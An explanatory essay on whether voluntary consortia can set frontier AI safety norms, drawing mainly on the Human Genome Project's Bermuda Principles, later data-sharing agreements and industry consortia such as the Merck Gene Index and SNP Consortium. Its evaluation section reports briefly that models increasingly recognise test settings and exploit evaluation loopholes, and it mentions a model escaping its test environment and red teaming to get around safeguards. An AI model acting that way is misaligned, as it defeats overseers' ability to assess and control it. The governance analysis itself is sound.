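# Can voluntary scientific consortia set safety norms for frontier AI?

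## What is a voluntary consortium, and what would a safety norm for frontier AI cover?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, but the same abilities can help someone break into a network or plan a biological attack. A small number of companies build these models, and most of what they do about the dangers is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) reported that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a document on how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

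Frontier AI has no global regulator. In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. This falls short of establishing an inspector with powers, and neither the United States nor China was on the published list of signatories. Existing law is patchy. The European Union has its AI Act. In the United States, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with frontier safety statutes by August, while Congress was still considering its own measures.

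Some people propose that the developers, or the scientists who work for them, agree on the rules themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026). Other fields have tried similar arrangements for decades, with very mixed results, and whether one could work for AI depends on details that the word "voluntary" tends to obscure.

### Norms, standards, sanctions and hold-outs

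A voluntary consortium is a body that organisations join without being legally required to, in order to pursue a shared task or agree on shared rules. Once they join, members may still face strict obligations, for instance because a funder makes its grants depend on meeting them.

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, written or unwritten, whose breach brings disapproval or some other penalty. A standard is a written specification precise enough for someone to check whether a member has met it. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl and signed by nine governments and nine companies in November 2026, illustrates the difference. Developers who signed it committed to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". This is a norm but not a standard, because one developer could publish a paragraph and another two hundred pages,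 and both could claim to have complied. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. That format would become a standard if someone specified it field by field, so that an outsider could check any company's report for missing information.

A sanction is any negative consequence that someone faces for breaking a rule. Fines, expulsion, lost funding, a journal's refusal to publish, and public criticism all count. A private letter of regret probably doesn't.

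A hold-out is an organisation that stays outside an agreement while others bear the burden of keeping it. Hold-outs are a problem because avoiding that burden can give them an advantage. If testing takes three weeks, a company that skips it can release its model three weeks sooner. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against an industry standards body. Meta would become a hold-out if such a body formed anyway and its members accepted delays that Meta did not.

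### Four kinds of body

People use "consortium" loosely for at least four different things, and what works for one of them need not work for another.

A research consortium exists to make a shared product. In the Human Genome Project, the standard example, laboratories in several countries divided up the work of reading human DNA, starting in 1990. Members need one another's output, so partners will notice if a laboratory damages the shared product by withholding its part.

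A standards body produces a shared specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, publishes the technical documents that let computers exchange data. Vermeer (2024) found in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the early habit of open collaboration among the task force's engineers persists in how it circulates those documents for comment. Such technical standards partly enforce themselves, since a device that does not follow the protocol cannot connect. Safety standards mostly lack that property, because a model runs just as well if its developer skips a test.

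A trade association serves the common interests of firms in one industry. The closest equivalent in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in July 2023. CNN (2023) reported that its stated mission was to develop best practices, promote research into AI risks and share information with governments and the public. These activities don't require a trade association to tell members when they have broken a rule.

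A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes rules for its members and enforces them, often with powers granted by law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the one for US brokerage firms. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explained that FINRA is private and funded by the industry but works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. FINRA is not really a voluntary consortium in the sense used here, because US law requires most brokerages to belong to it. If AI developers could decline to join a body modelled on FINRA, it would be a different sort of institution, even with similar rules.

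Real bodies mix these types. A trade association that starts drafting specifications, for example, is doing some of a standards body's work. This mixing worries firms that are left out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them.

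### What developers test and report

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, because the boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a model has. Its definition is also wider than most, and includes models that lead in one specialised domain, robots, and teams of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Two bodies could both promise to test "frontier AI" but mean rather different sets of products.

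A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they choose a danger and build tasks that stand in for it. The model attempts the tasks, often many times and with tools such as a code editor, and the testers score the results. For cyberattacks, the tasks might be programs with known flaws. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Evaluators also use red teaming, in which people look for ways to misuse the model or get around its safeguards.

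A good score on such tasks shows that the model can do them, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers may have set the model up poorly or the model may have behaved differently because it detected the test. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and any norm built on evaluations has this weakness too.

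A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer writes and publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Unless a law or an agreement prescribes the contents, the developer decides what to leave out.

In an incident report, a developer or user tells a regulator, other developers or the public about something that went wrong. What counts as "wrong" is not fully settled. The World Internet Conference counts an event as an AI incident if it leads to consequences such as physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A model that breaks out of its test environment and harms nobody would seem to fall outside that definition, although other developers would want to know about it. The signatories of the Paris Declaration took a broader view and saw value in sharing information on "AI control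 incidents" and other early signals of serious harm. Of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The decisions a norm would have to settle

Almost everyone in the industry could agree that developers should test their models and disclose the results. To make that norm checkable, a body has to decide what developers test and when, who does the testing, what threshold applies, and who receives the results. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, contains a proposal specific enough to show where the difficulties are.

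A safety norm must specify which models to test and which dangers to test for. Under the Hassabis plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the standards body would choose and keep updating. All other models would be exempt. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk domains, along with attempts to bypass safeguards and signs of deception. The body must also decide which form of a model to test, because a model may refuse a request with its safeguards on that it would fulfil without them. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, users can remove the safeguards.

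Hassabis suggests that developers share models for review "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this sets a maximum, so a developer who shared a model the day before release would comply. Release may also be the wrong time for review, or at least not the only time it is needed. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and a harmless model can later become more capable when someone connects it to better tools.

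Industry leaders disagree most openly about who should do the testing. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result, while an outsider has less at stake but knows the model less well. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release. Hassabis favored an industry-funded body like FINRA, Amodei a federal agency like the US aviation regulator, and Altman an international forum along the lines of the UN's nuclear agency. Hassabis would have the body write its first tests in consultation with the developers and later build its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see in advance. This is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a company that knows the questions trains its model to do well on them without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

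Discussions of the threshold often confuse two different ones. The first determines which models need testing, and the second determines which results are unacceptable and what must then happen. Hassabis describes how the body would set the first but gives no figure for failure. That is understandable in a short proposal, but a rulebook would need to specify, for example, whether a company whose model finds 77% of the flaws in a set of programs should delay its release, add safeguards or do nothing. The body also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A rule that required proof of danger would not have obliged the developers to act on those results.

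A safety norm would also cover who receives the results. Full results might go to a regulator, a summary to the public, and a warning to rival developers whose models may have the same flaw. Publishing everything is not obviously right, since a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack is partly a set of instructions for another. But the company that the findings would embarrass usually decides which ones are too sensitive to publish.

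### Four questions to ask of any such body

Four questions cover most of what matters about a body's record, whatever its rules: who joined, who complied, who checked, and what happened to those who did not comply. A hypothetical example shows why all four are necessary.

Suppose seven companies build frontier models, and five of them sign a pact to run the same cyberattack test on every new model and publish a summary within thirty days of release. A small secretariat keeps the records. In the first year, the five members release two models each, and the secretariat announces that eight of the ten summaries have appeared, a compliance rate of 80%.

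The two companies outside the consortium released four models and published no summaries, so summaries cover eight of the industry's fourteen models, or 57%. Six of the eight were on time, and the two late ones came from the same member. The secretariat had enough staff to repeat the test on only two models. It confirmed one company's figure and got a noticeably worse result for the other model. The fifth member, which published nothing, received a letter and kept its seat.

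Three of the five members had been publishing such summaries for years before the pact, and the six summaries published on time were theirs. The only summaries that can plausibly be credited to the pact are two late ones from one company. Members comply with a rule when their conduct matches it, but the rule has an effect only if it changes their conduct, and judging that requires knowing what they did before they joined. The pact's second year may well be worse than its first, since every member has now seen what happens after a breach.

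### Why people reach for genomics

People looking for a precedent tend to choose genomics. Its laboratories were rivals, the work was expensive and international, and the data raised serious fears about privacy, yet in the Bermuda Principles the sequencing laboratories agreed to release DNA data within a day of producing it. Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, calls the Human Genome Project a "playbook" and wants a Bermuda-style meeting at which governments and industry would set rules for new language models. Coral concedes that the comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike the genome, has no end point, and much of the technology is already in circulation. The meeting would also aim to help keep models open and spread their benefits, whereas a testing norm has to deal with results that a company would rather not have found.

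Famous precedents are also a biased sample. Vermeer acknowledges choosing nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as comparisons primarily because influential people were already citing them, and concludes that none is a perfect analogue for AI. The bias is worse with success stories. Suppose twenty sciences each held a founding meeting at which everyone agreed to share data, and the agreement lasted in only two. Later writers who studied those two would find an inspiring meeting at the start of each and recommend meetings, even though the same approach had failed in the other eighteen. Spectacular failures get written up too, so the bias does not only favour successes. The bodies most likely to be left out are those that met for years, issued guidance and changed nothing.

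## How did the Human Genome Project get rival laboratories to release data daily?

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of DNA data to laboratories studying the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which Sydney Brenner had picked as a research animal in Cambridge in the 1960s. Worm projects could run for years before anyone had a paper to publish, so the laboratories shared results through workshops and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, partly to avoid duplicating work.

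In the 1980s John Sulston, in Cambridge, began to map the worm's DNA, and Robert Waterston, in St. Louis, soon joined him. The two groups could build the map themselves, but they needed the other worm laboratories, about a hundred by the end of the decade, to connect it to known genes. Those laboratories had to see the map as it grew. The two central groups also refrained from exploiting the data before others could. Otherwise, a small laboratory that sent in its results would have been helping a much larger competitor.

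Daily sharing began only in late 1994. Until 1993 Sulston and Waterston released finished sequence promptly but held back their rough data, which had too many errors to be useful. Better software then made the rough data good enough to post on their own websites. Even so, in January 1996 the St. Louis laboratory was posting nightly, while the Sanger Centre, which Sulston now ran near Cambridge, was posting only weekly.

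In human genetics, by contrast, teams raced one another to find disease genes, and some kept data from competitors even after publishing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy, which funded the American part of the Human Genome Project, had required grantees since 1992 to release data within six months. That left time to check the data and file a patent, and few people objected.

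### Four days in Bermuda

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, invited the project's main participants to a meeting at a hotel in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 1996. According to Human Genome News' *International Large-Scale Sequencing Meeting* (1996), about fifty scientists came to compare strategies and discuss "scenarios for data release". At the time, around 99% of the human genome had yet to be sequenced.

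Between the second and third sessions, Sulston and Waterston proposed that everyone adopt the worm laboratories' practice. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software joins overlapping fragments into longer stretches called assemblies. Sulston and Waterston wanted laboratories to immediately release every assembly longer than 1 kilobase (1,000 DNA letters, or bases). They thought 1 kilobase was the shortest length likely to be accurate.

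The transcript records a good deal of unease. One participant did not want to see "sloppy stuff out there". Another said that many people disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks. Other projects were already using slower schedules. Those mapping mouse and human DNA had just moved from 90-day to 30-day release, and a plant genome project had settled on three months. Nobody seems to have shown that daily release was better than monthly release for coordinating the work. Sulston answered, at the meeting and again afterwards, that the rough data were only a "prerelease" that people could ignore, and that the finished sequence would be no worse.

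In the last session, Sulston drafted a statement on a whiteboard while Waterston led the discussion. The draft called for automatic release of assemblies over 1 kilobase, "preferably daily", and immediate submission of finished sequence to the public databases. The published version, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, is less strict. It says laboratories should release assemblies "as soon as possible", with automatic daily release "in some centres". The published principles cover only human sequence from large centres "funded for the public good", and the statement acknowledges that legal constraints might make them hard for some centres to implement.

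The text of the Bermuda Principles does not include the 24-hour limit for which they became famous. That limit entered policy in April 1997, when the NIH's genome institute called on its large-scale sequencing grantees to release assemblies of 2 kilobases or more within 24 hours (NHGRI, 2003). The institute's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (1998) credited the Bermuda meetings with suggesting the limit, so the funder had turned a norm the scientists agreed on into a standard.

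The participants approved the draft by a show of hands, each voting "on a personal basis". Accounts differ on how many supported it. The project's newsletter reported that the vote was unanimous. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH's genome programme, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place in his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust remembered some dissent. Maynard Olson, a leading genome mapper at the University of Washington, doubted that a majority had supported it.

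Olson had boycotted the meeting, although he favoured open data and had no wish to patent sequences. He said a laboratory head needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was working properly or a technician knew what he was doing. He also resented the "conversion of a technical issue into a moral one". Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of the Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, argued in *Science* that scientists should be wary of releasing unreviewed results. They did not mind some centres choosing nightly release, but objected to imposing it on every laboratory, including small ones that lacked the staff and computing to do it well.

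### Money, membership and patents

The show of hands could not bind anyone, because most people in the room had no authority to commit their governments. Collins later recalled that he was not sure he had the power to make the decision himself. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust made the principles binding through their grants. Maxson Jones and colleagues estimate that the two funders provided 90% of the project's human sequencing budget, and judge that they could have finished the genome without any partners. The Trust made the principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. The NIH's genome programme attached a summary of them to its own pilot grants on 9 April, six weeks after the meeting.

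The prospect of exclusion from the project put pressure on laboratories and countries that the two funders did not pay. Waterston remembered that if a laboratory's data "wasn't out there, it didn't count" towards the reference genome. China could join in 1999 only because its funders accepted daily release. Aristides Patrinos, the head of biological research at the US Department of Energy, was sceptical of nightly sharing but thought that the NIH "could have very easily ignored us" if his department had protested. The department was complying by 1998, though it never issued a formal policy.

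The Bermuda meetings, which the funders repeated in 1997 and 1998, also made performance embarrassingly visible. Laboratories registered the stretches of the genome they intended to sequence on a public website, which reduced the risk that two of them would do the same stretch. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released in the preceding year. A laboratory that had released 3 million bases could therefore reserve about 9 million, and one that had released almost nothing could reserve almost nothing. Releasing data became the way to get territory. (By 1998 several participants found the limits too tight, and the meeting agreed to treat claims as expressions of interest.)

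Each year the centres also had to compare what they had promised with what they had produced. The record of the 1998 meeting, which NHGRI (2012) released in response to a freedom-of-information request, includes the figures for thirteen centres. Some of these are shown below, in millions of bases of finished human sequence.

| Centre | Predicted for 1997–98 | Produced | Share of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
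| Sanger Centre | 35 | 21.4 | 61% |
| Washington University, St. Louis | 24 | 19.7 | 82% |
| Whitehead Institute | 20 | 6.9 | 35% |
| Joint Genome Institute (Department of Energy) | 20 | 4.7 | 24% |
| Stanford University | 5 | 0.35 | 7% |
| All thirteen centres | 156.4 | 75.2 | 48% |

These numbers measure output rather than speed of release, but comparing them showed that some laboratories had overcounted. The Whitehead Institute's total for February 1997 fell from 2.1 million bases to 0.08 million because the earlier figure had included work in progress. The Joint Genome Institute cut its own from 4 million to 0.96 million once it included only sequence that met the agreed quality standard. Elbert Branscomb, its director, called the system "punishment by public humiliation".

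Supporters also wanted rapid release to prevent patents on the sequences. In the early 1990s companies had begun seeking patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and many scientists feared that later researchers would need dozens of licences to do their work. Patent law requires an invention to be new and not obvious, so a claim on a sequence alone fails once the sequence is public. Daily release left little time for anyone to file first. The drug company Merck was already funding the public release of gene fragments for much the same reason.

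The American funders could not simply have banned patents on raw human sequence. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities, non-profit institutions and small businesses the first right to patent what they invent with federal research money. The NIH could tell grantees when to release data, but it could not forbid them to apply for patents without a formal finding of "exceptional circumstances", which it never made. Instead, in its April 1996 grant terms, the NIH described raw human sequence as "inappropriate material for patent filing" and said it would monitor what grantees did. Grantees appear to have avoided patenting raw sequence, though the project's laboratories went on patenting genes whose function they had worked out. The release requirement had much of the effect of a ban because it made patents on raw sequence not worth seeking.

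### How many laboratories kept to it

Compliance with the daily rule, taken literally, was poor. In 1997 some centres released data only quarterly, for technical reasons, and similar difficulties persisted into 1998. The 1998 meeting report states that most American, British and German centres were "achieving or aspiring to" immediate release, which doesn't distinguish the centres that did it from those that hoped to. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some centre directors never tried, because they thought daily release unrealistic or unwise. Daily release became easier after 1999, when the funders, facing a race with the company Celera, concentrated the work in five large centres. This gives some support to Venter and Adams's argument about the smaller laboratories.

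The record is much better by a fairer measure, which is whether data came out well before publication. By February 1998 the thirteen centres had deposited 93% of their finished human sequence in the public databases. Much of that would probably have happened without any agreement. The Sanger Centre and Washington University, whose leaders wrote the rule, produced 41 million of the 75 million bases finished in the preceding year (55%), and both had been releasing data early since before the meeting. The clearest evidence of the rule's effect comes from the other centres, in countries whose own policies conflicted with it.

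The conflict was sharpest in Germany. Its research ministry had brought eight companies into a consortium that paid for a patenting and licensing agency. In return, the companies got three months of privileged access to the German project's data, on top of the up to six months that scientists could keep the data confidential. European patent law also lacked the one-year grace period that Americans had after publishing a gene's sequence, so a German who published one immediately lost the chance to patent it, even if the gene's use was well understood.

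In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that if the restrictions continued, Germany was "not, in fact, participating in the Human Genome Project". André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. The ministry suspended the companies' privilege that month. By the 1998 meeting it had formally ended the privilege for the sequencing laboratories, but it kept it for its other genome laboratories until 2004. Officials later said they mainly wanted to keep German scientists as equal members of the project. Germany risked losing its place among the producers of the data, though not its access to them, since they were public.

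In Japan, finished sequence had to pass through a government agency, which could delay its release by up to six months. Collins, Patrinos and Morgan complained in March 1998 that only one of the four Japanese groups was releasing its rough data quickly. The agency never adopted the principles in writing, but it had an unwritten understanding that a new programme, which began that October, could follow them. Two groups finished their grants under the old rules. The agency's delays may partly explain why the University of Tokyo had placed only 57% of its finished sequence in the databases by February 1998, although the Joint Genome Institute, which had no such agency to go through, had placed only 74%.

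French policy also favoured patents. The national sequencing centre, Genoscope, released its in-house data immediately but could not promise the same for collaborations with other French laboratories. Its director, Jean Weissenbach, said it lacked the Sanger Centre's power to impose terms on partners. In all three countries, scientists were able to comply because they had exceptions and officials paid little attention, while national policy still favoured commercialising research.

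### Checking one another's sequence

Rapid release made Olson's worry about quality more pressing. The data went into a database overnight without review, and nobody was likely to sequence the human genome a second time to find the mistakes. The 1997 Bermuda meeting set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases and proposed that each centre send its raw data to two others for checking, in the hope that the checkers would compete to find errors.

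*Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999) describes a trial involving nine NIH-funded groups in the spring of 1997. The organisers picked two finished pieces of DNA at random from each laboratory. Two other laboratories reassembled them from the original machine files and counted the differences from the published version. The method could distinguish good data from bad. A second round in September added fresh sequencing to settle disagreements and gave each producer a chance to respond. It covered 37 pieces (1.7 million bases) of the 420 then available.

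A laboratory had sent one of the 37 pieces of DNA by mistake. Of the other 36 pieces, 22 met the standard. Ten had between one and two errors per 10,000 bases, though for seven of those, one of the two checkers found that the piece met the standard. One was somewhat worse. The remaining three had more than five errors per 10,000 bases and contained almost half of all the single-letter errors. The checkers also found four pieces assembled incorrectly. More than half of the single-letter errors looked like manual editing mistakes, which a laboratory could correct from its existing data.

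According to NHGRI's record of the 1998 meeting, the laboratories that fell short re-analysed their sequence until it met the standard, and support for the exercise at the meeting was unanimous. But the two checkers agreed on a piece's quality band in only 28 of 37 cases, and they often disagreed about individual errors. The checking was also an enormous burden on centres already running at full capacity, and Felsenfeld and colleagues saw advantages in giving it to a single dedicated centre. A third round, which began in November 1998 with 17 producers, still had the laboratories do the checking.

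This was possible only because the centres shared their raw files. In 2004, a team at the Stanford Human Genome Center that included Tsai and Myers ran a much larger check, using laboratory experiments and computer analysis to examine finished sequence from the major centres. BioSpace's *The human genome sequence measures up* reported that the samples met or exceeded the accuracy standard.

### The bargain over credit

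Scientists build careers on being the first to publish an analysis, and a laboratory that posts its data every night makes it easier for rivals to publish before it does. For some years, the funders dealt with this by restricting how others could use the data. In December 2000, the NIH's genome institute extended its policy to the weekly release of raw machine data. It let anyone use the data for any purpose except publishing an analysis of a whole genome before the laboratory that had sequenced it did.

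By 2002 scientists were arguing openly about whether such limits were fair. In *Revisiting Bermuda* (Genome Biology, 2003), Collins complained that people who "had not produced a single base pair" had written papers describing an organism's genome. A few had not even acknowledged the source of the data. Reviewers or editors had caught some of these papers before publication. One dispute, over the parasite *Giardia lamblia*, appeared in *Science*.

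In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about forty people to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, including data producers, users and journal editors. The resulting report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (Wellcome Trust, 2003), divides responsibility among funders, producers and users. Funders should make free release a condition of funding for any "community resource project", meaning one whose main purpose is to create data or materials for other scientists. Producers should release everything immediately, and could publish a description of their plans at the start for users to cite. Users should cite it and respect the producers' interest in publishing their own analysis, but there would be "no restrictions on the use of the data". Producers were to accept the possibility that some users would behave badly as a "necessary risk".

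This settlement was lopsided because a grant condition backed the producers' duty, while only etiquette bound the users. The NIH's genome institute proposed dropping its publication exception the following month. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist who attended, defended the burden on producers by arguing that it applied only to "big expensive monopolistic projects", where funders had given a few large centres money that might otherwise have gone to many competing laboratories. A producer with a near-monopoly at public expense owes the public more than an ordinary laboratory does. Later meetings in Amsterdam (2008) and Toronto (2009) nevertheless extended rapid pre-publication release to other kinds of genomic data and to protein research, again without formal enforcement.

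The argument for immediate release weakened as it was extended to other kinds of research. In studies that search many people's DNA for variants linked to a disease, recruiting and examining the donors is the expensive part, and it often happens years before any DNA data exist. For these studies, the NIH gave contributors an embargo period, when others could use the data but not publish on them. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?* objected in 2010 that the twelve-month maximum might be too short for researchers who could not analyse their data as quickly as American groups.

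In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, two contributors to dbGaP, the NIH database that holds such data, reported that recipients had published before the embargo ended. Those reports came from a small group of respondents, so they are weak evidence of how common breaches were. Fewer than a fifth of the users in the study had contacted the scientists who collected the data, although the database encouraged them to. The paper recommended a longer embargo and help from reviewers, editors and the NIH in catching violations before publication. Nanda and Kowalczuk (2014) were less concerned, writing in *Unpublished genomic data* that sharing could leave producers vulnerable but that the process usually worked well.

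The dispute over the use of shared data continued after the agreements meant to settle it. The Fort Lauderdale agreement never defined how people could use the data, and Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019) blamed that gap for years of debate over whether data producers had a tacit right to publish first. *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, which had fifty co-authors, raised the issue again in *Science* that year. It noted that some funders still required immediate release, while others let scientists keep data private until their first publication.

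### A community norm or a funder's rule?

Accounts of the Bermuda Principles usually credit scientific community spirit, and they are partly right. The American funders' own rule had given laboratories six months to release data. Working scientists who had tried daily release proposed it and persuaded sceptics by argument. Collins, a former gene hunter, was "taken aback" when Sulston first demanded immediate release as a condition of collaborating, but he came to support it within a few years. Rosenthal was ready to give up a large grant for the principle. Several centres fell months behind, but Maxson Jones and colleagues describe no laboratory that lost its funding as a result.

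Community spirit does not explain who changed course, or when. The German ministry lifted its restrictions after the dominant funders sent a letter questioning Germany's membership of the project. Japan reached an unwritten arrangement after a similar letter, and China accepted the rule as a condition of joining. The threat of a sanction can make people comply even if nobody carries it out, particularly when two organisations control nine-tenths of the money.

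The Fort Lauderdale agreement offers a rough test of whether grant conditions mattered more than shared norms, because data producers and users belonged to the same scientific community and had heard the same appeals. Producers worked under grant conditions and mostly released their data early, though seldom daily. Users were bound only by etiquette, which some ignored. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence on breaches is anecdotal and a missing deposit is easier to notice than a rival quietly writing a paper. Still, it suggests that Bermuda was a funders' rule drafted by scientists. It also mattered that scientists drafted it, because Sulston and Waterston were asking other laboratories to do something their own already did at least weekly, so nobody could tell them it was impossible.

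## Did the sharing norm hold once companies owned the data?

The Bermuda Principles bound laboratories that depended on public or charitable grants. Companies were sequencing human DNA at the same time with their own money, so no grant funder could require them to share their data. Some gave it away anyway, while others sold it or kept it secret. All of them heard appeals to scientific openness, but each company's decision depended much more on how it made money.

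### Merck and the gene fragments

In 1991 Craig Venter, then at the NIH, began identifying human genes by reading a short piece of each, typically 300 to 500 bases long, which he called an expressed sequence tag (EST). An EST can identify a gene but usually reveals little about what the gene does. The NIH applied for patents on thousands of ESTs, and the applications also claimed the whole, still unknown genes they came from (Sturdy 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*). The US patent office rejected the applications and the NIH gave up, but by then Venter had left to run a non-profit institute. Its commercial partner, Human Genome Sciences (HGS), and another company, Incyte, were each building a private EST database. By early 1994 HGS had filed for patents on 9,900 sequences, and Incyte claimed to have filed for 40,000 more.

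Drug companies, like the scientists, feared having to buy many licences. The terms of access were also a problem. Eisenberg (1996), in *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics*, found that HGS let academic scientists see its undisclosed sequences only if they agreed in advance to give it rights over any resulting products.

In September 1994 Merck, a large American drug company, announced that it would pay for an open alternative, the Merck Gene Index. Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis would sequence ESTs and release them to public databases, usually within 48 hours. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) gives three reasons for the policy. The first two were a belief in open science and a wish to block patents on gene fragments. The third was legal. Merck was paying through a non-profit unit, so it had to show that it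 got no privileged access.

The policy also made commercial sense for Merck. It sold small-molecule drugs, which it could patent without owning any DNA sequence, so ESTs were only a research tool to it, whereas HGS and Incyte were selling the ESTs themselves. Merck's project cost under $10 million, while Pfizer and Upjohn had each agreed to pay Incyte $20–25 million for non-exclusive access, including purchases of its stock, and SmithKline Beecham had agreed to pay HGS $125 million for three years of exclusive access. Merck could use equipment already bought with public money, and it got other materials at nominal cost because the results would be free to all.

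Merck also expected academic scientists to use the sequences to work out what the genes did, which it had no particular advantage in doing itself. Bennett Shapiro, its head of basic research, made this argument at a 1996 workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Intellectual Property Rights and Research Tools in Molecular Biology* (1997). He said Merck paid for a tiny fraction of the world's biomedical research and benefited enormously from the rest. But Merck evidently had no general preference for openness. Shapiro said it had become keener on patents and would now patent a kind of laboratory test that companies had once left open, so that it could trade it for access to other firms' tools.

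By the autumn of 1996 the project had deposited 366,592 sequences, which BioWorld reported as representing 50,605 genes. It had produced more than three-quarters of the human gene sequences in the public databases. (The gene count was much too high. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so many of the fragments must have come from different parts of the same gene.)

The private databases survived Merck's project and gained customers. Incyte had one subscriber when Merck announced the project and ten about two years later. HGS and SmithKline Beecham brought four more drug companies into their arrangement, for at least $140 million over five years. Incyte and HGS could copy everything Merck released into their own databases, so the public collection could never overtake theirs, and they also sold software and information about which tissues used each gene. Users of the public data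 also couldn't be sure that it would stay free, because US patent applications were secret until the patent office granted them, and HGS or Incyte might have filed first.

### Ten competitors pay for one map

The next contest was over single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people differ by one base. Researchers use them as markers to find genes involved in disease and to predict how patients will respond to a drug. In April 1999 ten drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer and SmithKline Beecham, joined the Wellcome Trust to produce a public map of SNPs. The SNP Consortium (1999) set out a two-year budget of $44 million in a summary it gave the NIH that July. Each company would pay $3 million and the Trust would pay $14 million. The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs and map at least half of them.

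Members got no early access to the data, so any drug company could have stayed out, saved its $3 million and downloaded the map on the same day they did. But hold-outs did little harm, because a rival's use of the map did not make it less useful to the companies that had paid. Each member got a $44 million map for about 7% of the cost. Members had also considered waiting for academic projects, helping to speed those up, or letting specialist firms build the map and then buying licences from them. California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*, a digest of press reports from the launch, described the project as partly a way to stop upstarts such as Celera from patenting important variants and locking out competitors.

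Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, adds a regulatory motive. Some future drugs would be safe or effective only for patients with certain variants, so doctors would need a genetic test before prescribing them. The members hoped regulators would approve such drugs more easily if other scientists could check the markers used in the test.

The consortium released its data more slowly than the Bermuda Principles would have required. It held back each SNP until it knew the SNP's position in the genome, which took about three months. It was concerned that a company could combine a newly released SNP with private data and patent the result. But keeping the SNP secret was also risky, since someone else might find it independently and patent it first.

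The consortium dealt with this by filing its own patent applications, which it never intended to turn into patents. Once it had mapped a SNP, it converted the application into a "statutory invention registration". Under US law at the time, an applicant who did this gave up the right to a patent, but the document still counted as prior art (evidence that an invention is not new) from the day of filing. If the consortium filed an application on a SNP in March and released it in June, a company that first found the same SNP in April could not patent it, even though it had no way of knowing about the March filing. Eisenberg notes that the secrecy also made it hard for rivals to tell which SNPs were still worth patenting. But scientists who needed the data quickly had to wait for the release or go to a private database.

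Joining was voluntary, but the obligations afterwards were fairly strict. Members could not withdraw unless the project underperformed. The sequencing centres that the consortium hired had to follow its patent plan and meet quarterly targets. The consortium could move work away from a centre that fell behind. The project easily beat its target. According to *Openness as infrastructure*, 1.4 million SNPs were public by the end of 2001 and 1.8 million eventually, for a little over $50 million. Public science made this much easier, because the consortium had planned to do about three-quarters of its mapping by computer, using the sequence that the Human Genome Project was releasing.

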